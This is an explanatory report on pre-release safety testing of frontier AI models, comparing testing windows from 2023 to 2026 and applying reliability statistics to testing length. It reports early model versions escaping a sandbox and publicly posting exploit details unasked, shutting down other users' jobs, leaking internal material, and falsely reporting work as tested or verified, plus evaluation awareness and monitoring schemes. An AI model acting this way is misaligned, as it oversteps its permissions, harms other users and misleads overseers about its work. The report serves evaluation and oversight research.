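# How long frontier AI models should be safety-tested before release, and whether testing can overlap deployment

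## What is tested before release, and what counts as release

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of current capabilities. Before releasing one, a company conducts pre-deployment evaluation, in which its staff, and often outside testers, test the model for dangerous abilities, harmful behaviour and weak safeguards. The developer usually reports the results in a system card published with the model.

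Nobody has settled how long the testing should take, or whether all of it must end before anyone uses the model. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a suggestion from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a similar wait of nine months. These waits are hard to compare without knowing what counts as a test, what each wait delays and when it starts.

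### The kinds of test

Capability evaluations measure whether a model can do something dangerous, such as guide a novice towards a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Some are sets of questions graded by software. Others give the model tools and a goal and have it act as an agent. In a "capture the flag" task, for example, it has to find a hidden item inside a target computer system. Testers want the upper limit of the ability, so they try to draw it out with better prompts, more tools, more computing time or further training on the task, a process called elicitation. They often test a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the safeguards of the version meant for users. A poor score after weak elicitation is little evidence that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI's safety policy, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), treats the result of any single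 round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

Alignment evaluations test whether a model deceives users, conceals what it has done, works around restrictions or cooperates with obvious misuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a large evaluation in which an automated auditor ran the model through simulated conversations, experts read hundreds or thousands of transcripts, and researchers examined activity inside the network. A model's behaviour can be unrepresentative when it recognises that it is being tested, a persistent problem called evaluation awareness. Anthropic found internal signs of this awareness in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural test suite.

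Safeguard evaluations test the protections around a model. These protections include the model's trained refusals and its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests. Testers called red-teamers act as adversaries and look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting the model that get past the protections.

Uplift studies use human subjects. For example, one group might have the model and another only web search while both attempt steps in a laboratory protocol. The difference in their success is an estimate of how much the model helps.

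The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a taxonomy from an industry body, generally places capability tests after the model has learned to follow instructions and before the developer installs guardrails. Safeguard tests need the guardrails in place, and testers should repeat the tests if the developer retrains the model, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. Safeguard testing therefore happens close to the planned release date, and a late change to the model can force testers to redo part of it.

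### Who does the testing

AI companies still do much of the testing internally, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. They also bring in outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that measures how much AI systems can do on their own. Government bodies test models too, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

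An outside evaluator's access window is the calendar time during which it can use the unreleased model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists what the institute needs during that time: the helpful-only version as well as the one meant for release, the ability to switch off safeguards and fine-tune the model, and regular talks with the developer's technical staff. The institute writes and reviews its tests, and even drafts its report, before access begins, so that preparation doesn't use up access time. It does not certify models after testing because it considers the science too young for an outsider to give confident assurance that a system is safe.

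### From checkpoint to published weights

A developer makes a model available in several steps and can undo less at each one. Claude Mythos Preview went through the early steps in the first months of 2026, and a later Anthropic model went beyond them.

At various points during training, the developer saves the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each saved version is called a checkpoint, though Anthropic calls it a "snapshot". Almost everything is reversible at this stage, because the developer can discard a checkpoint, return to an earlier one or change the training. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times after seeing worrying behaviour. The exceptions are theft of the weights and anything the model does outside its test environment. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and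 send the researcher a message. Anthropic reports that the model did so and then, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites.

The next stage is internal deployment, which Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. They expect the most advanced systems to be used internally first, because an AI company's own researchers are the scarcest labour it could automate. Anthropic used to allow internal use as soon as tests during training suggested that a snapshot was ready. For Mythos Preview it added a gate, a decision point that a model may pass only once it meets stated conditions. For 24 hours, only a small group had access while staff from several teams tested the model. The staff found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, and wide internal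 use began on February 24.

The company could still withdraw the model at any moment, but that would not undo what the model had already done. When a researcher asked an early version to end one evaluation job, it shut down all similar jobs, including those of other users. Another time, an early version posted internal technical material on a public page. Other effects, such as code that staff have adopted or a later model that the system helped train, are harder to see and last longer.

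In April Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to trusted partners, selected organisations that get a model before the public does or, in this case, instead of the public. These partners maintain important software infrastructure, and their terms allow them to use the model only for cybersecurity work. A developer with so few users can deal with each one directly and cut off any of them. But the model's mistakes now affect systems outside the company, and Anthropic urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse.

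Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 covers a wider release. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners with some safeguards lifted. Fable 5, which has extra classifiers against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, went on general release on June 9, 2026. Both names refer to the same weights, so a single model can be at two stages of release at once.

Models offered through paid access or general release are often hosted, meaning that the weights stay on servers the provider controls and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. Paid access limits use to paying customers, while general release opens it to as many people as the provider allows. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) explains that in either case a host can track activity, limit the rate of requests and revoke access. Anthropic had to revoke access within three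 days of release. On June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using both models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and restored general access on July 1. A provider can therefore stop use of a hosted model almost at once, but users keep whatever they have already obtained from it.

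Publishing the weights ends this control. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model, and users can weaken or disable its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies and has few ways to track misuse. Restricting downloads to approved people is unreliable, because they can pass the file on. In 2022 Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that they leaked after 12 days. Tests before publication also have to allow for users who retrain the model, so OpenAI's policy lists planned publication of the weights as a reason to include fine-tuning in the tests.

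"Release" ordinarily means making a model available to the public, but legal definitions may also cover earlier uses. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union, and judged that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. Some definitions explicitly include internal use. Company practice has moved the same way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

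### Three ways to arrange testing and release

The developer can finish testing and then release. This delays the release, but users never encounter the faults that the tests catch. However, testers catch only what they manage to simulate. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed the most concerning behaviour, which emerged later in monitored internal use. Anthropic explains that the automated auditor struggled to imitate very long working sessions, many of the worst acts were rare, and a small group of testers could not supply the variety of ordinary use. A longer review would have helped testers catch rare behaviour, but it would have done less to make the tests realistic.

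In a staged release, testing continues while access widens in steps. An early example was the language model GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 in four sizes, smallest first, over nine months, while it and outside partners did research on the model. Other staged releases widen the group of users instead. Faults can still slip through, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) notes that the resulting harm may be smaller when the developer finds them early. This benefit depends on somebody studying each step before the next one and having the authority to stop the release.

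The remaining choice is to release first and test in use. It relies on post-release monitoring, which means watching a model's use and effects to find faults that testing missed. In its pure form, this approach would involve no tests before release. Anthropic's older practice for internal use was a partial version, in which it checked models during training and relied on experience with them for the rest.

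One model can go through more than one of these. Mythos Preview had to pass a short review before wide internal use, its worst faults appeared during that use, and it was then released to a limited set of partners. Whether testing may overlap deployment therefore has to be decided separately at each step. The answer depends largely on how far the possible damage could be reversed and how soon monitoring would detect it. Overlap is easiest to defend for a hosted model with a few closely watched users and hardest for published weights, because developers can use a fault found after release to improve the next model but cannot recall the copies already published.

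### The three settings of a time rule

A waiting period is the minimum time a developer must wait before putting a new model to a stated use. According to annawang, any such rule sets how long the wait lasts, what it blocks, and when it starts.

How much testing fits into a day depends on what counts as testing, how many people work on it and how much computing they have. The AI Security Institute estimates that its lightest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Anthropic ran roughly a dozen assessment tracks in parallel during its 24-hour review, which would amount to about a dozen staff days if each track occupied just one person. The computing budget limits how many transcripts testers can generate and how long the model can work on each task, and rare misbehaviour may show up only in a very large number of transcripts. Extra staff and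 computing can shorten much of this work, but they help less with an uplift study, whose human subjects need time to carry out their tasks.

The rule could block public release, internal use or further training. annawang would block all internal use except safety testing, and let training continue. A block on training would give developers a reason to pull out fewer checkpoints for testing. It would also create what the post calls an "algorithmic overhang", in which methods keep improving during the pause and the next training run could then make a larger jump. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting regulators block commercial release, internal deployment or training if they judge the risk unacceptable.

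When the testing period starts can matter as much as how long it lasts. Anthropic published the Mythos Preview system card on April 7, which was 42 days after the first version entered wide internal use. The count would be lower if it started from the final snapshot, because Anthropic kept changing the training in between. Nearly all the significant incidents involved versions earlier than that snapshot.

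If the testing period starts at the first checkpoint, testers have plenty of time but spend some of it on a model that nobody will release. Starting at the final checkpoint ensures that they test the right model, but every late fix restarts the period, which gives the developer a reason to leave small faults unfixed. The compromise is to start at a checkpoint "sufficiently similar" to the final one. The AI Security Institute has considered doing most of its testing on such "proxy" models, but it considers how to define similarity an open scientific question.

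### Two meanings of "unverified"

People use "unverified" both for a model whose safety nobody has established and for an output, such as code, a proof or an action, that someone relies on before checking it. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 fit for release to partners, yet Anthropic also lists cases in which the model reported a production release as healthy without sufficient verification, or claimed to have tested work from end to end when it had not. Conversely, a mathematician can rely on a proof from a model that has had no safety testing if a proof-checking program has confirmed every step. A waiting period applies to the model, so someone still has to check its outputs, however long the wait.

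## How long testing has taken, 2023 to 2026

Where developers or evaluators have published dates, outside testers have usually had between a few days and four weeks with a frontier model before its release. The best-known exception is GPT-4, which outside experts tested over six months. Anthropic's 14-day wait before internal use is about as long as many of these testing periods. The AI Futures Project suggested nine months, which would be longer than outside experts had with GPT-4.

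### GPT-4 and the reported cut

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company had been evaluating the model, attacking it as an adversary would and improving its safeguards since training ended. It began recruiting outside experts that August. The Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023) reported that fifty academics and other experts helped test the model over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used it to suggest a new nerve agent.

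In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that OpenAI now gave its staff and outside groups days instead of months to test its models. The article, reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025), drew on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing, who said the tests had become less thorough. People familiar with the matter blamed competition. Some testers of o3, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, had less than a week. One of GPT-4's testers recalled that the team had needed two months to find some of the model's dangerous abilities. The article also reported that OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models to measure their potential for misuse, but had done so only in a limited way, on an older and weaker model.

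OpenAI replied that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly through automation, and that it had still tested the models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It added that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning and that it was confident in its own methods. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini gave a biological-task result for a fine-tuned version of only one model, the earlier GPT-4o.

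Automation probably explains part of the change. Once someone has written the questions and a grading program, running them on a new model takes days, whereas the experts who tested GPT-4 had to work out much of what to ask as they went. But software does less to speed up the invention of new tests. The AI Security Institute also advises against making strong claims from automated tests alone, because these tests don't mirror real use, the grading can be wrong, and better elicitation might raise the score. The evidence that some of GPT-4's capabilities took two months to find is one anonymous recollection. Today's prepared tests might have found those capabilities in the first week or missed them altogether.

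### The published durations

Most of the dates since GPT-4 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6 gather published access times, then spot-checked and corrected the results. Entries in the table below that name miclchen rely on this compilation, which mostly quotes system cards and METR's reports. Two of the other entries come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two Claude Sonnet models. The evaluators include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio, which tests them on biology.

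The compilation's latest entry is GPT-5.5, from April 2026. News reports on Claude Mythos Preview and later models say whether the AI Security Institute had access, but not for how long. The institute tested Mythos Preview while most European agencies had little contact with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed that it had opened talks about the model. The German agency had not been able to test it directly.

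In September the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. But Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which says the institute had never before been excluded from pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Citing Politico, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that later that month the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep Claude Opus 5.5 and two new GPT-6 models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had confirmed the request when the article appeared. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, points out that an evaluator who starts after release can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before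 launch.

"Not stated" in the table means that the source in the last column gives no figure.

| Model and release | Tester | Access window | Testing time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 50 outside experts | Not stated for individuals | Six months for the group | Financial Times |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Not stated | miclchen |
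| GPT-4o, May 13, 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release, then until late June | Not stated | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | METR | From September 3 | 6 days | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 12, 2024 | METR | From August 28 | 12 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly one week | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Not stated | miclchen |
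| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (system card) or three weeks (METR) | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Outside evaluators | One week | Not stated | Charnock and colleagues |
| GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | METR | From July 10 | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 29, 2025 | AI Security Institute | From September 22 | A week or less | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
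| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | From November 4 | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 24, 2025 | AI Security Institute | From November 13 | 8 days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | At least 2–3 days of red-teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 5, 2026 | Apollo Research | From January 24 | Not stated | Anthropic |
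| Claude Opus 4.6 | AI Security Institute | Not stated | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | One week | Not stated | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 7, 2026 (partners only) | AI Security Institute | Not stated | Not stated | The Decoder |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 9, 2026 (same weights as Fable 5) | AI Security Institute | Not stated | Not stated | Ticong |
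| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 1, 2026 (partners only) | AI Security Institute | None before release | None before release | ITPro |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AI Security Institute | Before release, length not stated | Not stated | ITPro |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 22, 2026 | AI Security Institute | Reportedly none until after US testing | Not stated | ITPro |

METR's four weeks with GPT-5 is the longest recent window for a single evaluator. The period from July 10 to August 7 contains 20 working days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. It is unclear from public information whether METR kept its access until release day.

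### Whether the windows shrank

METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days with o1-preview in September 2024 to three weeks with GPT-5 in August 2025. In between, it had seven days with GPT-4.5 and two to three weeks with o3 and o4-mini. The Financial Times described a cut in testing time over the same months, but the two accounts are compatible because the newspaper wrote that *some* testers of o3 had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators generally get days when they need weeks, though they acknowledge that some recent evaluations ran for longer. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access one developer gave an outside evaluator was between two and three weeks.

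The AI Security Institute had about a week with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5, three working days with Opus 4.6, and no time with Mythos 5.1. These figures look like a decline, but the first three span less than five months, and haste was not the reason the institute was excluded from Mythos 5.1. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to that model.

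GPT-4's six months are not directly comparable with the later figures. They cover a whole testing programme involving 50 people, during which OpenAI was also building the safeguards. The later figures mostly cover one organisation's share of the work shortly before release. A fair comparison would need either the time each GPT-4 tester had or the total time spent testing a later model, counted from the end of training. OpenAI's account of GPT-4 gives the date it began recruiting experts but not how long each one had access.

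GPT-4 was also unusual for its period. METR, then called ARC Evals, evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a post on LessWrong, METR seems to have had no special access to new models between then and the time of the post, and other evaluators seem to have had little. METR's six days with o1-preview therefore followed a gap in access, not a series of long tests. OpenAI later widened the group of testers, and *Early access for safety testing* invited safety researchers to apply to examine its next frontier models. The other slow release from the early period was GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, so both long cases come from one company and one family of models. OpenAI's *GPT-4V System Card* records that the company finished training it in 2022 and gave some users early access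 before making it broadly available.

Short tests at OpenAI also predate the 2025 report. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again* cites a 2024 account that the company left its safety team little time to test GPT-4o and sent launch party invitations before the team had run its tests. Yet outside red-teamers worked with versions of GPT-4o from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June. Some testers can therefore get much more time than others with the same model, and some testing can continue after release.

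Testing windows shortened considerably between GPT-4 and late 2024, even allowing for the poor comparison. Since then, published testing times have varied between three working days and about three weeks, with too few cases to establish a trend.

Companies would now find it hard to repeat GPT-4's schedule because they release models so often. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 73 days after Opus 4.5, so a six-month test of the older model would have been less than half finished when its successor came out. A smaller step between models may justify a shorter test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that basic access, in which an evaluator can only send prompts and read the answers, might suit a minor update, while a large jump in ability calls for more access. Judging whether a particular test window was too short therefore requires some measure of how much the model had changed, as well as the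 length of the window.

### What fits into a week

The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into three tiers. The first consists of quick automated tests for signs of trouble across many areas. If any result is surprising, the institute moves to the second tier, in which staff tailor the elicitation to the model, develop new attacks and add some expert red-teaming. This takes another one to two weeks. The third tier is for large jumps in ability or worrying results from the second. It includes full expert red-teaming, sometimes with an uplift study, and can take several weeks.

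Because one tier's results trigger the next, the times add up. A one-week window allows the automated tests and perhaps a start on the second tier. If the automated tests find something alarming on the fifth day, little time remains to investigate it, so a short window is least adequate for the models that most need testing. The institute describes the tiers as an ideal it is still working towards, and it does not know how often a model would pass the first tier despite a problem that the third would find.

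Charnock and colleagues make a similar distinction. They argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing benchmarks and simple attacks to find obvious weaknesses, but usually lack the time to design new methods, build software that helps the model use tools, or rerun tests that failed for technical reasons. This comparison is for a fixed number of staff, so a longer window means more hours of expert work. Charnock and colleagues also think that deeper access can make up for some lost time. For example, evaluators who can see the probability that a model assigned to each possible next word need fewer repeated samples to estimate how it usually behaves.

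Preparation helped the institute get results in its eight days with Opus 4.5. Its staff had already built software that simulates realistic coding sessions, and they used it to look for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found none. They also compared Opus 4.5 with Sonnet 4.5 on how often each model remarked that it was being tested. But the tests covered a limited set of scenarios and only one kind of risk.

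Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026, and a second on January 26. Anthropic released the model on February 5. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often said that it thought it was being tested. Apollo therefore believed that it would learn little without substantial further experiments and that these would take significant time to develop, so it decided not to give a formal assessment. According to the summary it co-wrote for Anthropic's system card, its testing should not be counted as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

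Apollo needed time to invent tests that the model would not recognise, and more days of the same tests would have helped little. It could only learn how badly its existing tests worked once it had the model, so preparing everything in advance, as the AI Security Institute does, cannot fully solve the problem. Apollo did not say how much time would have been enough, and the new tests might also have failed because the model recognised them. Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment, which shows how little power an outside evaluator had over the release.

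A developer also needs time after testing to act on the results. METR finished evaluating o1-preview three days before OpenAI released it, and shared preliminary results on GPT-5 six days before release. If the AI Security Institute's eight days with Opus 4.5 were calendar days, they ended about four days before release. In three to six days, a developer could postpone a launch or tighten a filter, but would struggle to retrain the model and have outsiders test it again.

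### Gaps in the record

The published testing durations are not a representative sample. miclchen included only models with at least an approximate disclosed duration, and many others had outside testing of unknown length. The undisclosed durations could be longer or shorter, because companies have reason to advertise long testing periods, while evaluators have reason to disclose short ones to explain the limits of their findings. METR, for instance, wrote that it had tested o3 and o4-mini in "only three weeks".

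Developers also publish some of their documentation after release. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is dated August 8, almost three months after the launch. Anthropic (2026) published its report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 five days after releasing the model. The testing itself may not have been late, but people outside the companies could not have examined these documents before the models were released.

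Calendar time is also a poor measure of work. An evaluator may spend part of the window setting up the model or writing the report. Few of the sources give the number of testers, and they mix calendar days, working days and rounded weeks. Microsoft's AI Red Team put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 for several weeks, which is more people than the 50 who tested GPT-4 over six months. Without the hours that each group worked, nobody can tell which model received more testing. (Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its team was not an independent evaluator either.)

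Finally, testers often had a different version of the model from the one the public received. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the AI Security Institute and Apollo tested early versions of Claude models. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to release a model different from the one tested. OpenAI replied that the tested checkpoints were "basically identical" to the released models.

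That is not safe to assume, though it may be true of a particular release. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had managed before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Longer access windows can worsen the mismatch between the tested and released versions. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change considerably during the 20 working days before its release.

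## What theory says about how much testing is enough

The testing periods since 2023 reflect what companies and evaluators could arrange, so they are weak evidence of how long testing should take. Statistical theory gives the number of trials needed to show that a failure is rare. Economic theory compares the harm that another month of testing would probably prevent with the losses from the delay.

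### The rule of three

Suppose that an AI model has the same probability p of failing each time it runs, and that no run affects another. A failure might be deleting a user's files or helping with a request that the model should refuse. The chance that n runs in a row all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out any value of p that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. The usual cut-off for "very unlikely" is 5%, so the highest failure rate they cannot rule out is the solution of

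(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean runs is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. For example, 300 clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence.

Showing that a model fails less than once in a million runs takes 3 million runs without a failure. If each run is a long task lasting 2.4 hours, and the developer can run 1,000 at a time, testing would take 7,200 hours, or 300 days. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million runs and 474 days.

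If the model passes and goes into general use at 10 million runs a day, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean 10 failures a day. That would hardly matter if the failures were botched restaurant bookings, but it would matter if they were wiped databases.

On the same assumptions, shorter tests support much weaker claims:

| Testing time | Clean runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate |
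|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours, as in the internal review of Claude Mythos Preview | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 3,000 |
| 14 days, as in Anthropic's wait before internal use | 140,000 | 1 in 47,000 | 210 |
| Four weeks, as in METR's window with GPT-5 | 280,000 | 1 in 93,000 | 110 |
| Nine months, as the AI Futures Project suggested | 2.7 million | 1 in 900,000 | 11 |

The bound depends on the number of runs, and time matters only because computing power is limited. A developer that could run 10,000 tasks at a time would finish the nine-month programme in 27 days. A waiting period set in days, with no minimum amount of testing, therefore guarantees very little about rare failures.

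The same arithmetic is the main statistical argument for letting testing overlap deployment. At 10 million runs a day, a minute and a half of ordinary use contains as many runs as a day of testing. But those runs are evidence only if somebody can recognise a failure. If ten failures occur each day and monitors inspect one run in a hundred, they will see a failure about once every ten days.

Short tests are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. A model that can write a working exploit will usually do so in a good share of attempts once testers have found the right prompts and tools, so a few hundred attempts may be plenty. The main limit is then how good those prompts and tools are. Rare misbehaviour, such as a model trying to cover its tracks once in 100,000 tasks, takes far more attempts to find.

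### Why engineers gave up on proving very high reliability

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. The usual safety target for critical systems in civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In 1993 two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, worked out how long it would take to test software to a similar standard in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in 10 billion hours, so testers running one copy would expect to wait more than a million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still expect to wait 114 years.

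Butler and Finelli also examined two shortcuts. The first is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. For one experimental program, the trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. The second shortcut is to feed the software its inputs faster than it would receive them in use. This could work for a system that gets one input a day, but flight-control software gets ten or more a second and already keeps its computer busy. Testers must also decide whether each output was right, which often takes longer than producing it.

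AI developers have an advantage in testing because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, whereas few laboratories could afford more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant flight computer. But someone still has to judge what the copies did, and checking a transcript of a long working session takes much longer than checking a number from a flight computer.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by treating probability as a degree of belief. They imagined an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for some time without failing. This observer should believe that the program will run for at least a further time t with probability

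t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the failure-free time so far. Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half. After 1,000 clean hours, in other words, there is an even chance of a failure within the next 1,000. Counting runs instead of hours, an AI model that had completed 3 million clean runs over 300 days would have an even chance of failing within its next 3 million. In general use at 10 million runs a day, it would get through those in just over seven hours.

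An observer with good reason to trust the program beforehand can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of someone who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but who will test it for only a thousand. That person must already more or less believe the program is that reliable before testing starts.

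A developer's record is one possible source of such belief. If a method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that the next will be acceptable is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten acceptable models in a row, the chance that the eleventh is unacceptable would be one in twelve. This calculation assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every way that matters, which is doubtful when a company is releasing it because it can do more.

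Longer testing also brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so testers remove them early and the rest are harder to find. Littlewood and Strigini show this with data from a command-and-control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and running the repaired version for a long time seems to be the only way to become confident in it. This is an argument for restarting the count after a late change to an AI model.

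In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, they would need to go 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

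Real cars will sometimes kill people, so in practice they would need many more test miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing this reliably would take about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years of driving. If they were only 5% safer, it would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far fewer miles. The same fleet could show that its injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months.

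Comparing AI models is difficult for the same reason. To show that a new model fails 20% less often than a predecessor that failed once in a million runs, a developer would need about 124 million runs, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula. These would take 34 years if each run lasted 2.4 hours and 1,000 ran at a time. Testing can therefore support a claim that a new model is slightly safer than the last one only when the failures in question are fairly common.

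Some engineers thought this pessimism went too far. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Looking back after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied ever having set a fixed limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system, the claim and the testing budget. They also accepted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But as the number of runs grows, more of the remaining doubt concerns whether the simulation is realistic and whether the grading program detects failures.

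In 1993 they advised against relying on any one piece of software to be extremely reliable. Under guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry, engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate protection as well. An AI developer can similarly add a monitor that blocks harmful actions. If the model misbehaves once in 1,000 runs and the monitor independently misses one case in 1,000, harm gets through once in a million runs. Testers can check each figure with about 3,000 failure-free trials, instead of the 3 million needed to test the combination directly.

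The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. The programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everybody. A monitor built from a similar AI model could easily fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors.

### When clean runs mislead

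All these calculations depend on the test runs being independent samples of real use. Test runs of AI models often are not, and adding more runs of the same kind does not correct the problem.

Test runs are not independent when testers reuse material. If 3 million runs consist of 3,000 scenarios repeated 1,000 times each, and failure depends mainly on the scenario, the evidence is closer to 3,000 independent trials than to 3 million. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about one in 1,000. Writing more scenarios takes skilled work, which is one reason extra computing cannot fully replace extra time.

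The tests may also leave out whole kinds of use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program has no single reliability, because the same program can work well at one site and badly at another. In the 24-hour review of Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic could have run a thousand times as many short sessions and still not learned much about the very long ones that its auditor struggled to imitate. The failure rate can also change after release, as people find new uses for the model and connect it to new tools.

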